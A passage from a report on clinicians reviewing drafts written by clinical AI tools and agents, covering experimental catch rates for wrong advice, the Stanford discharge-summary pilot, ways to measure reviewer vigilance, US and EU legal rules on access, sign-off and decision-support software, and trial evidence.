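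These experiments all used doses from reinforcement-learning recommenders or imitations of them. A language model can support a wrong dose with a fluent clinical argument and may leave out the finding that would have exposed the mistake. Clinicians might catch far fewer than 83% of such drafts.

### Wrong advice in other settings

Outside intensive care, clinicians have done much worse. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

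In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when participants saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not restore it, even though some of them showed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of explanations that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, though bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

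If both effects carried over to practice, a tool would improve average accuracy as long as its bias affected fewer than about 28% of patients:

4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 11.3) ≈ 0.28

However, the average hides the harm to some patients. If the bias affects people over 80, younger patients benefit from the tool while older ones get worse diagnoses than they would have without it. Even then, a hospital that measures only overall accuracy could report success.

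Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a study with an even lower catch rate, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. The same paper cites a radiology study in which specialists rejected poor advice much more often than non-specialists did, though specialists sometimes followed it too. Catch rates can differ as widely as 10% and 83% because they depend on how obvious the error is and how well the reviewer knows the subject. A hospital therefore cannot apply a catch rate from one study to another kind of draft, or assume that a resident who spots an absurd noradrenaline dose will also spot a wrong antibiotic.

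### Hospital summaries at Stanford

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot, begun on 1 August 2025, that tested an AI agent's drafts in an ordinary 24-bed medical unit rather than in intensive care. Each morning, the unit's 11 physicians received an email with the agent's summary of each patient's stay, which they could use or ignore when they wrote the discharge summary.

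The software, MedAgentBrief, wrote a first draft from the admission notes and the latest progress note, then revised it using the other notes in date order. It also cross-checked the text and added citations to reduce hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the record. The results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the tool produced 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges and physicians used its text for 57% of the discharges.

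Physicians gave feedback on 100 of the summaries:

| Problem reported | Share of the 100 summaries |
|---|---|
| Omission | 25% |
| Inaccuracy | 20% |
| Hallucination | 2% |

Reviewers rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's figure of 21 for mild harm cannot be right, because it would bring the total to 110, whereas 11 would bring it to 100.

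The draft that caused most concern correctly described a change from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor might have thought the infection still needed treatment. Two independent investigators later judged that the draft posed no risk.

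These figures describe the drafts, so they are evidence about e. They do not give the share of errors that physicians caught, because nobody compared the signed summaries with the full records. Of the 100 feedback responses, 88 concerned drafts that physicians had used, and only 12 came from the 165 discharges where physicians had not used the draft. If physicians tended to discard the worst drafts without comment, the feedback makes the tool look better than it was.

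The physicians also misjudged how much time the tool saved them. More than 65% thought it saved time, and nearly a third said it saved over 15 minutes per summary, but the system's logs showed savings of three minutes at most. Stanford's researchers suggest that correcting a draft felt easier than writing one, and burnout scores did fall. Feeling less effort is good for physicians, but it may also mean that they are checking less, and the pilot could not distinguish between these explanations.

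Physicians' own summaries also contain errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compares summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians reviewed both versions without knowing who or what had written them. Practical Reviews gives an average of 2.9 errors per ChatGPT-4 summary and 1.8 per physician summary. The analysis dates from July 2024, and newer models may do better, but a hospital should still compare an agent's drafts with what its own doctors write under the same pressure.

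The amount of editing is a poor substitute for such a comparison. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text by other physicians. The model's summaries were at least as complete and concise, but they contained more invented statements. A draft can therefore need less editing and still contain more invented statements, which are the errors that matter most.

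### Why omissions are harder to catch

The Stanford paper, as TechTarget quotes it, sorts the omissions into three categories: drafts left out plans for stable long-term conditions, failed to convey that a diagnosis was uncertain, or gave a detail too little emphasis. The paper argues that physicians could identify these omissions on review. But the researchers learned of the omissions from the physicians' reports, so the 25% is a minimum that excludes any omission no physician noticed.

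A reader can doubt a false statement and look it up because it is on the page, but to notice an omission, they must already know the missing fact or search the record for it. Suppose the summary of Mrs Pryce's stay contains 20 statements, each linked to its source. Checking them all at 15 seconds each takes five minutes. If her record contains 150 notes and reports, reading each for one minute to look for important omissions takes two and a half hours, which no ward doctor will spend at the end of a shift.

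Suppose Mrs Pryce usually takes a blood thinner, the team stopped it before placing her central line, and the agent's summary does not mention the drug. Everything in the summary is true and every link works, but the ward doctor has no reason to restart the drug. If she stays off it, she may develop a clot.

The resident who signs has a better chance of noticing if they stopped the drug themselves, but staff change so often that the person signing may not have been there. April Liang, one of the Stanford physicians, found the summaries most helpful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One summary highlighted anaemia that had not been central to the patient's stay. A doctor who is new to a patient can learn from such a summary but is badly placed to fill in what it omits.

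Specialists may also disagree about what a complete summary should contain. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI-written summaries in 150 case comparisons. They agreed moderately about completeness, but the estimate was imprecise, and true agreement could have been as low as 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital would have to decide what a summary must include before it could count omissions consistently.

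Ordinary software could help catch some omissions by listing every regular drug that staff stopped, every positive culture and every result still outstanding, and prompting the agent's reviewer to include or dismiss each one. Mrs Pryce's blood thinner would then appear on the screen even though it was missing from the draft. The list would not include a doubt that a consultant mentioned once in a long note.

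### Explanations, sources and uncertainty

Explanations are the best-studied remedy, and the results are disappointing. Nagendran and colleagues' 2024 paper describes how a doctor who sees unsafe advice should read the reasons, find them deficient and reject the advice. But in an experiment with non-clinicians that the paper cites, people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whatever its quality. Having an explanation may have reassured them so much that they did not examine it.

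Explanations may add little to the benefit of an AI's prediction, even when they do no harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, so better explanations may still prove useful.

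Links to sources help a reader check a statement, rather than persuading the reader to believe it. MedAgentBrief's drafts had citations and few reported hallucinations, but the pilot had no comparison group without citations. Links also don't show what a draft leaves out.

The intensive care experiments provide little evidence about the effect of displaying uncertainty. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors single recommended doses without a range. In the London simulation, one of the four explanations described how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, but doctors saw all four at once, so nobody can isolate its effect. Sivaraman and colleagues displayed five ranked treatments and how often doctors had chosen each in the past. Clinicians did not agree with the AI more often as a result, and they found the cases harder than when they had no AI. Finding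 them harder may have been an improvement if the cases really were difficult.

One clinician moved away from restarting a vessel-narrowing drug because the same display showed that few others had done so. Other clinicians worried that the display would steer novices towards common mistakes. A hospital that adds such a display should check whether it corrects errors or only makes doctors' decisions more alike.

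### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have clinicians make their own decision before they see the tool's answer. The doctors in the London simulation did this, and their catch rate of 83% is good. But all 38 decided first, so there was no comparison group. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to see the advice before or after they prescribed and include both safe and unsafe doses.

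Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice could make them reject more good advice as well as more bad, so a study of this approach would need to include both. The seven clinicians in Sivaraman's study who ignored the AI mostly relied on their first assessment, and some criticised the recommendation without reconsidering their own view. A doctor who has written down a dose can compare it with the AI's draft, but may also be inclined to defend it.

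The step would also add a little over an hour a day, at 20 seconds for each of 200 drafts. It does not help with long summaries, because the doctor would have to write the whole summary to make the comparison.

### Planted errors

A hospital can measure how many errors its staff catch by planting drafts it knows are wrong. The London study did this in simulation, and a working unit could do the same if the software blocked each planted draft even after someone signed it. The doctor would then learn at once what the error was. The simulation did not address whether this would keep staff alert or merely annoy them, and the question remains open.

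It takes many planted errors to get a useful measurement. The uncertainty in a catch rate measured on n planted errors is roughly

95% margin = 1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If one resident catches six of ten, that resident's true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Planting errors in two drafts a day would give the unit 100 in 50 days, but would not produce a fair score for any individual. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones. A tenfold overdose is easy to invent and spot, and a test made up of such errors would repeat the main weakness of the simulations.

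### A second reviewer

If a second reviewer independently catches 60% of the errors that the first one missed, the four wrong drafts a day fall to 1.6. In practice, the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and may trust it. The evidence on double-checking drugs gives little reason to expect the two checks to be fully independent.

Doctors in the London simulation could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one, which seems more efficient than checking everything twice. Those with under five years' experience asked more often than seniors (70% and 28%). With those requests counted, the less experienced doctors stopped or escalated unsafe advice 94% of the time, compared with 91% for seniors, a difference that was not statistically significant. But no senior colleague actually gave an opinion, and Festor and colleagues assumed that one would most likely have rejected the unsafe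 dose.

Asking also had no downside in the experiment. If doctors asked as often about 200 real drafts a day, ten of them wrong, the intensivist would get about 74 calls, only six of them about a wrong draft. The intensivist could become less vigilant too.

A bedside nurse could also catch unsafe advice, but the simulation tested only whether a nurse could persuade doctors to accept it. Each doctor received two unsafe recommendations, and after one of them the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had meant to stop the unsafe dose let it go ahead. A more useful experiment for Mrs Pryce's unit would have the nurse question a dangerous dose that the doctor had accepted.

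Two reviewers can also help a hospital estimate how many errors both have missed, if they read the same drafts without seeing each other's marks. Say that the first finds 12 omissions and the second finds ten, six of which are the same. The first reviewer has caught six of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 60% and a total of

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 omissions

Together they have found 16 omissions, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if some omissions are hard for everyone to notice, such as the omission of a doubt buried in one of 150 notes. It still gives a hospital a figure for the omissions that nobody reported, which the Stanford feedback could not.

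## What the law requires of access limits and human oversight

The main American and European rules require hospitals to limit access to records, to have authorised people sign orders and, for some AI systems, to assign trained people to oversight. None of them requires a hospital to know what share of an agent's errors its clinicians catch. Most of the rules predate agents, so hospitals have to work out how rules for people and ordinary software apply to a tool that drafts orders.

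### Patient records under American law

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, includes a Privacy Rule, which governs who may use health information and for what purpose, and a Security Rule, which governs the protection of electronic records. Both rules bind hospitals and their business associates, the outside companies that handle patient data for them. The supplier of an AI tool is usually a business associate.

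The Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard limits the use and sharing of health information to what the purpose requires. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, lists exceptions. The most important one covers disclosures to, and requests by, a healthcare provider for treatment. If Mrs Pryce moves to another hospital, her intensivist can therefore send the accepting doctor her whole record.

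The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, but not uses, such as a nurse opening a record in the nurse's own hospital. For uses, the hospital needs a policy that identifies which people or groups need access, to which types of information and under what conditions, but nobody has to review each use. HHS accepts a policy that lets doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record as needed, if the hospital states this explicitly and justifies it.

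An American hospital can therefore probably comply with the law by using role-based access and a well-written policy. The phrase "involved in treatment" suggests a care team, but the guidance does not require software to check who is on it. A record system may comply even if it lets nurses break the rules by opening the record of a maternity patient they are not treating.

The exception fits an AI supplier less well, because a software company does not treat patients. J. J. Keller's *164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a reprint of the rule, shows that the minimum necessary duty also applies to business associates. On that wording, a hospital that sends records to a supplier's early-warning score should send the vital signs and laboratory results the score uses, but not the psychiatric notes.

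The Security Rule is more technical. Under eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, the online text of the regulation, systems may give access only to "persons or software programs" that hold access rights, so someone must deliberately grant those rights to an agent. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* lists two further requirements: a unique name or number to identify and track each user, and a procedure for emergency access. A shared service account that hides which clinician asked the question appears to conflict with the user identification requirement.

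The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 164—Security and Privacy* (2021) gives hospitals a lot of freedom in how they comply. They can take account of their size, the cost of a measure and the likelihood of harm. The regulation divides measures into "required" and "addressable". A hospital can decline an addressable measure that would be unreasonable in its circumstances, but it must document why and adopt an equivalent if that is reasonable. Risk analysis and regular log review are required, but a procedure for checking that each employee's access is appropriate is only addressable. The regulation does not specify how much of the log a hospital must read, so checking a small sample could be enough.

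In January 2025, HHS proposed extensive changes to the Security Rule that would make nearly all the addressable measures compulsory and require hospitals to test certain measures at least once a year. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the work as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) points out that the new date is only a projection. A hospital that buys an agent today has to comply with the existing rule, but it would be sensible to ask whether the product could meet the stricter one.

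### Patient records under European law

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. This limit applies even when the purpose is treatment, because the GDPR has no equivalent of the American treatment exception. Article 25 requires organisations to build the limit into their systems' default settings and expressly covers who can access the data. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work.

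The GDPR does not define a care team, but national law can come close to defining one. Sweden's Patient Data Act allows people who work for a healthcare provider to read a patient's record only if they take part in that patient's care or need the information for another reason in their healthcare work. The provider must limit each person's access to what their duties require and check access logs systematically and repeatedly.

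Mrs Pryce's nurse and the night resident meet the first condition. The second condition allows for people who are not on any bedside team, such as a pharmacist who covers six wards. It is also the most likely basis for running an early-warning score over every inpatient. It is so broad that a hospital could use it to justify almost any access, which may be why the Swedish privacy authority puts an analysis of needs and risks first in its advice. Inspectors in Norway found that a duty to limit access does not by itself produce narrow limits.

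### Who may sign an agent's draft

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet its Conditions of Participation. These rules require a practitioner to date, time and promptly authenticate every order. That practitioner must be the one who gave the order or another who is responsible for the patient's care, and must have authority under state law and hospital policy.

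The conditions have no separate category for orders drafted by software. An agent is not a licensed practitioner, so its vasopressin draft is not a valid order until the resident signs it. Once signed, it has the same status as an order the resident typed, whether the resident spent two seconds or two minutes on the draft. If an agent used the resident's login to sign it, the record would look compliant even though no practitioner had approved the order.

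The requirement that the signer be responsible for the patient also matters when a patient changes wards. If an intensive care resident signs an old draft order for potassium three hours after Mrs Pryce has left the unit, the resident may still have ordering rights in the software but no longer be responsible for her care.

"Promptly" can mean after the order is carried out. In an emergency, a nurse can act on a doctor's spoken order before the doctor signs it, but the doctor has already made the decision. When an agent saves a draft, nobody has made a decision yet, so a hospital should not treat the draft as a verbal order and carry it out before someone signs it.

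Standing orders are the nearest thing in these rules to advance approval for an agent. A hospital may use electronic standing orders, order sets and protocols if it meets four conditions:

- The medical staff and the leaders of nursing and pharmacy have approved them.
- They agree with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups regularly review whether they are still useful and safe.
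- An authorised practitioner responsible for the patient promptly dates, times and authenticates them in the patient's record.

Suppose the unit's potassium protocol specifies a dose for each range of blood results. The committee can read the protocol and know which dose each result will lead to, so software that applies those doses stays within what the committee approved. A language model that works out its own dose does not, even if the committee approved buying the model. The conditions also leave open whether software may start a protocol that a nurse would otherwise start, so a hospital would need to check state law before allowing it.

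### What the EU AI Act requires of makers and hospitals

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and divides those duties between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect many diagnostic, decision-support and triage tools to count as high-risk.

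Article 14 deals mainly with design. The maker must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
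- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a stop

The Act names automation bias as a particular concern with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as Mrs Pryce's agent does. But the duty is only to enable people to remain aware of the bias. A maker might argue that training and an on-screen reminder are enough, though the eye-tracking results from the London simulation suggest that awareness does not necessarily lead to better checking.

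Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so one overseer is enough for a drug dose.

Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the maker's instructions, monitor how it works, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as Dennstädt and colleagues quote it. The night resident has the authority to reject a draft, but support is more doubtful when one resident covers twenty patients and the intensivist is at home. The article does not mention time, but that support could reasonably include time to read the draft. Only 26% of the hospital representatives in an EU survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite felt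 ready for the Act.

Their guide gives August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties become enforceable, but the EU has since postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had entered into force and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, which should include medical devices.

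A decision support tool that is a medical device normally becomes high-risk through the product route if an outside body has to assess it before sale, although Dennstädt and colleagues associate clinical decision support with Annex III. An agent that recommends vasopressin should therefore come under the August 2028 date, while software that only ranks patients in the emergency department might have to comply eight months earlier. In the meantime, makers still have to demonstrate safety and clinical performance under the EU's separate regulation on medical devices.

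### When clinician review exempts software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency revised in January, explains how it interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four of the statute's criteria, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out:

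1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring devices.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion requires that a doctor be able to examine the reasons for the software's advice. If the software also meets the other three criteria, the FDA does not regulate it as a device, so the clinician's review largely replaces the regulator's.

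To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers state who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and validated it. FDA also recommends that the output show the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the particular patient. This recommendation can conflict with access limits, because an agent cannot report a result as missing if the record system withholds it without notice.

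Urgency can rule out the exemption. FDA says software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also says automation bias increases when a situation demands urgent action. Mrs Pryce's blood pressure of 58 needs urgent treatment, so an agent that recommends vasopressin for her is probably a device, however good its citations are. It would probably also fail the first criterion, because FDA treats repeated monitor readings as a pattern. It would probably fail the third because it proposes one specific treatment when others are possible.

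The guidance contains several examples that resemble tools used in intensive care:

| Software function | How FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Standard order sets for admission to critical care | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Options for intravenous fluids, based on a daily blood panel | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| One antibiotic suggested from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
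| Risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, for planning | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Risk of death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Deterioration alert from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | Device |
| Advice on transferring a stroke patient to a major centre | Device |

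Whether software counts as a device depends more on the decision it supports than on the ward where it is used. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) transcribes a March town hall at which an official said that use in an acute setting or with intensive care patients does not automatically make software a device. Even a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion. A discharge score like Pacmed's, which estimates risk over seven days and which doctors can discuss on the morning round, would have a better chance of avoiding device regulation than an hourly alert like Kaiser Permanente's. The official also said that software based on a large language model can meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.

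The same function can be time-critical in one case and not in another. A suggested antibiotic for a stable patient resembles the example in the table, but the same suggestion for Mrs Pryce at three in the morning looks time-critical. FDA has not said how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical, and Covington lists this among the questions the revision left open.

The exemption also depends on the maker's intended use. A company could sell an agent for non-urgent decisions, and a night resident could use it for a patient in shock. The hospital would have to prevent that use or accept that its staff were relying on software whose exemption assumed they had time to check it.

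When a tool is classified as a device, its maker generally has to meet the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness, which may include authorisation before sale, but the classification does not itself ban the tool.

### What changed from the 2022 version

The wording of the 2022 guidance treated urgency differently. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that FDA excluded time-critical software under the third criterion, along with software that gave a specific output or directive.

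| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical use | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth criterion |
| One specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails it, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |

The second change helps makers more, because they no longer need to add weak alternatives to a recommendation just to produce a list. The first change has little practical effect on intensive care. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions under the third criterion, and several of its examples still cite the third and fourth criteria together.

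Critics also question the evidence behind the rule on urgency. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA cites only one paper to support its concern about automation bias, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. The concern is plausible, but the London simulation could not test it because it had no time limit. An experiment that gave one group two minutes and another ten would be a better basis for the rule.

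### Professional and accreditation policies

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data, wants oversight to cover more than sign-off. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divides oversight into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. The clinical loop covers who prompts the tool, who reads its output and whether they accept it. The governance loop covers which tools a hospital deploys and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers monitoring after deployment.

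The resident's signature on orders drafted by Mrs Pryce's agent is part of the clinical loop. Someone else has to decide whether the agent may draft vasopressin orders at all, and someone has to notice if its drafts get worse after a software update. AMIA also wants humans to review a system's explanations and documentation, so review by a second AI model would not be enough by itself.

AMIA's treatment of risk is less convincing. It calls for more human oversight where the potential harm is greater, but it also states that a tool's risk depends on the degree of human supervision, and it describes tools with a clinician in the loop as generally lower-risk. A hospital could therefore call a dangerous tool low-risk because a doctor signs its output. It would be better to assess the harm a wrong output could do first, and to count the doctor's review as protection only to the extent that someone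 has measured how well it works. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, likewise argue that oversight requires competence and independence as well as a person's presence.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. It covers governance, staff training, ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. A hospital does not lose its accreditation merely by ignoring the guidance, because it is not an accreditation standard.

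### Duties to have a control and duties to test it

The legal duties differ in how much evidence they require that a control works.

| Rule | Control required | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | A policy on who may use which information | A justification for access to whole records |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Access rights, unique identities and emergency access | Risk analysis and regular log review |
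| GDPR | Access limited by default | Regular tests of security measures |
| Medicare conditions, single orders | A responsible practitioner's signature | The dated and timed signature |
| Medicare conditions, standing orders | Approval by medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders | Agreement with guidelines, and regular safety reviews |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can oversee effectively | The maker's assessment before sale |
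| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers with authority and support | Monitoring and logs |
| US exemption for decision support | A basis that the clinician can review | No routine test of whether clinicians review it |

Evidence requirements are weakest for sign-off. In the earlier example of 200 drafts a day, a unit could show a valid signature for every order that took effect and still let four wrong ones through. The rule on single orders would not reveal these errors, because it requires a signature but no measure of what the reviewer caught. The American exemption has a similar gap. FDA said at the town hall that it has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show independent review, though it may request such information if it doubts that a product qualifies.

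Access limits are easier to test than clinician sign-off, and the GDPR and the Security Rule give hospitals more reason to test them. A tester can sign in as a nurse with two patients and ask the agent about a third. Testing sign-off requires planting errors in drafts and waiting some weeks to see whether clinicians catch them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act may eventually push European hospitals to do this, because it is hard to monitor a system whose safety depends on its reviewers without monitoring the reviewers. Until then, a hospital can use its purchase contract to require the maker to report how many wrong drafts clinicians caught in testing, how obvious the errors were and how long the clinicians had to find them.

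## Results in hospital use and the dispute over relying on clinicians

Trials in working hospitals can show whether patients do better when clinicians use AI tools under supervision. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo, Ruiz-Cacho and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for randomised trials up to November 2025. They found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI tools and five tested other computerised decision support.

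### Ten randomised trials

In eight of the ten trials, the tool improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two trials reported fewer deaths, one testing a sepsis prediction model and the other a machine-learning early-warning system. Most trials showed no consistent effect on patients' outcomes.

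A tool can appear to improve "at least one" process measure by chance. A useless tool tested on ten independent measures at the usual 5% significance level has about a 22% chance of doing so. Even a real process gain may not benefit patients. For example, recognising sepsis an hour earlier helps the patient only if staff then treat it earlier.

Munoz and colleagues assessed the trials with RoB 2, a standard method for judging the risk of bias, and CONSORT-AI, a reporting checklist for trials of AI. They found that trial reports often left out where the training data came from, which version of the algorithm ran, and how staff interacted with it. If a report doesn't describe how staff used the AI, a hospital cannot tell whether doctors in a successful trial checked its advice carefully or accepted all of it. Staff who know which patients have the AI may also watch those patients more closely,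 which would make the AI look better than it is.

Most other research on AI in intensive care is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that more than 95% of critical care studies are retrospective and 80% to 90% have a high risk of bias. Those figures describe the wider literature, not the ten randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, found that the reviews rarely addressed whether predicted probabilities were accurate or the models useful in practice.

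There is even less evidence on agents. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, reviewed 28 reports, 13 of which described systems that met all their criteria for an agent. Only two of the 13 tested a live workflow with nurses. The reports did not establish that the systems had lasting benefits for patients or reduced nurses' work over a whole episode of care. A planned trial, MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, would test language-model decision support in 1,000 adults in medical intensive care, with a composite of medical errors as its main outcome. Its registry entry lists it as not yet recruiting.

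### What a supervised tool leaves unmeasured

A trial that compares a supervised tool with usual care measures the tool and its supervision together. Suppose 100 patients under usual care suffer 20 medication errors, and 100 patients whose doctors review an agent's drafts suffer 14. These invented results fit very different accounts of what the review contributed:

| Errors if nobody had reviewed the drafts | Effect of the review |
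|---|---|
| 30 | Prevented 16 errors |
| 14 | None |
| 10 | Added 4 errors, for example because doctors replaced correct doses with wrong ones |

The trial would produce the same two numbers, 20 and 14, in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need two groups that use the same tool under different controls. Nobody would let an agent start vasopressin without a doctor's review, but a trial could vary when doctors see the draft. Researchers could also save every original draft and have independent pharmacists count the errors in the drafts and in the signed orders. That would measure how many errors the review removed and added, but not whether patients did better.

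Munoz and colleagues do not report a comparison of different forms of supervision. The Pennsylvania warfarin trial did vary the form of control, but it tested ordinary software across whole hospitals. The Kaiser Permanente programme introduced its remote nurses and its model at the same time.

A small change to an alert would be enough to let software order a treatment without a clinician's prior approval, as designs for a trial called PRECISE show. Doctors often give infected patients normal saline, a plain salt solution. An algorithm identifies patients who might be more likely to survive with a balanced solution, whose salts are closer to those in blood, and the software prompts the clinician to change the order. Researchers have made mock-ups of two versions of this alert. One has buttons to accept or reject the change. In the other, the software has already ordered the balanced solution,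 and the clinician has to cancel that order to reverse the change.

The versions differ most when clinicians don't respond to an alert. Suppose the software issues 100 alerts, five of them wrong, and clinicians respond to only 40. With the accept button, the other 60 patients keep the fluid their doctor ordered. All 60 would receive the new fluid under automatic substitution, which would be the wrong choice for about three of them but would give about 57 a beneficial treatment they would otherwise have missed. A trial that randomised clinicians to the two versions would measure the effect of requiring approval, because both groups would use the same algorithm.

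### What clinicians in Atlanta would trust

The mock-ups come from *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, October 2026), a study of staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. In early 2025, 57 clinicians completed a survey, 39 of them from intensive care and 13 from emergency departments. Eleven people, including six nurses, also gave interviews.

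| Patient | Respondents who would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| Not yet diagnosed, in the emergency department | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

Trust was significantly higher for the stable patient than for any of the others, among whom it did not differ significantly. Darla and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, introducing AI for less acute patients first so that clinicians gain confidence before using it on sicker ones. This would be a cautious way to start, but the survey measured opinion, and a tool that clinicians trust with stable patients may still be unreliable in septic shock.

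The responses also varied with the question. When five doctors and advanced practice providers discussed a 54-year-old man with septic shock, they were sceptical about using AI for the first fluids and for a simple choice of antibiotic, but more open to it for harder decisions, such as which vessel-narrowing drug to use, provided they trusted the data. In the survey, however, antibiotic selection was the most popular use, chosen by 41 of 57 respondents, while only 18 chose management of vessel-narrowing drugs. The five clinicians may have been judging where they needed help rather than where they trusted the software, but they are too few to settle the matter.

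Ten of the eleven interviewees preferred the alert with accept and reject buttons. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. Each pair of mock-ups differed in several ways, and everyone saw them in the same order, so nobody can attribute these preferences to a single feature. Some of the researchers are also investigators in PRECISE. They warn that clinicians may prefer a less effective design, such as an optional alert that staff can easily miss. Leaving out the word "AI" would also be a problem, because doctors who don't know that a model produced the advice cannot watch for a model's typical mistakes.

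All 57 respondents rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. These attitudes are sensible, but the experiments with wrong advice give little reason to think that explanations alone will help doctors catch more errors.

### The case against the clinician as final check

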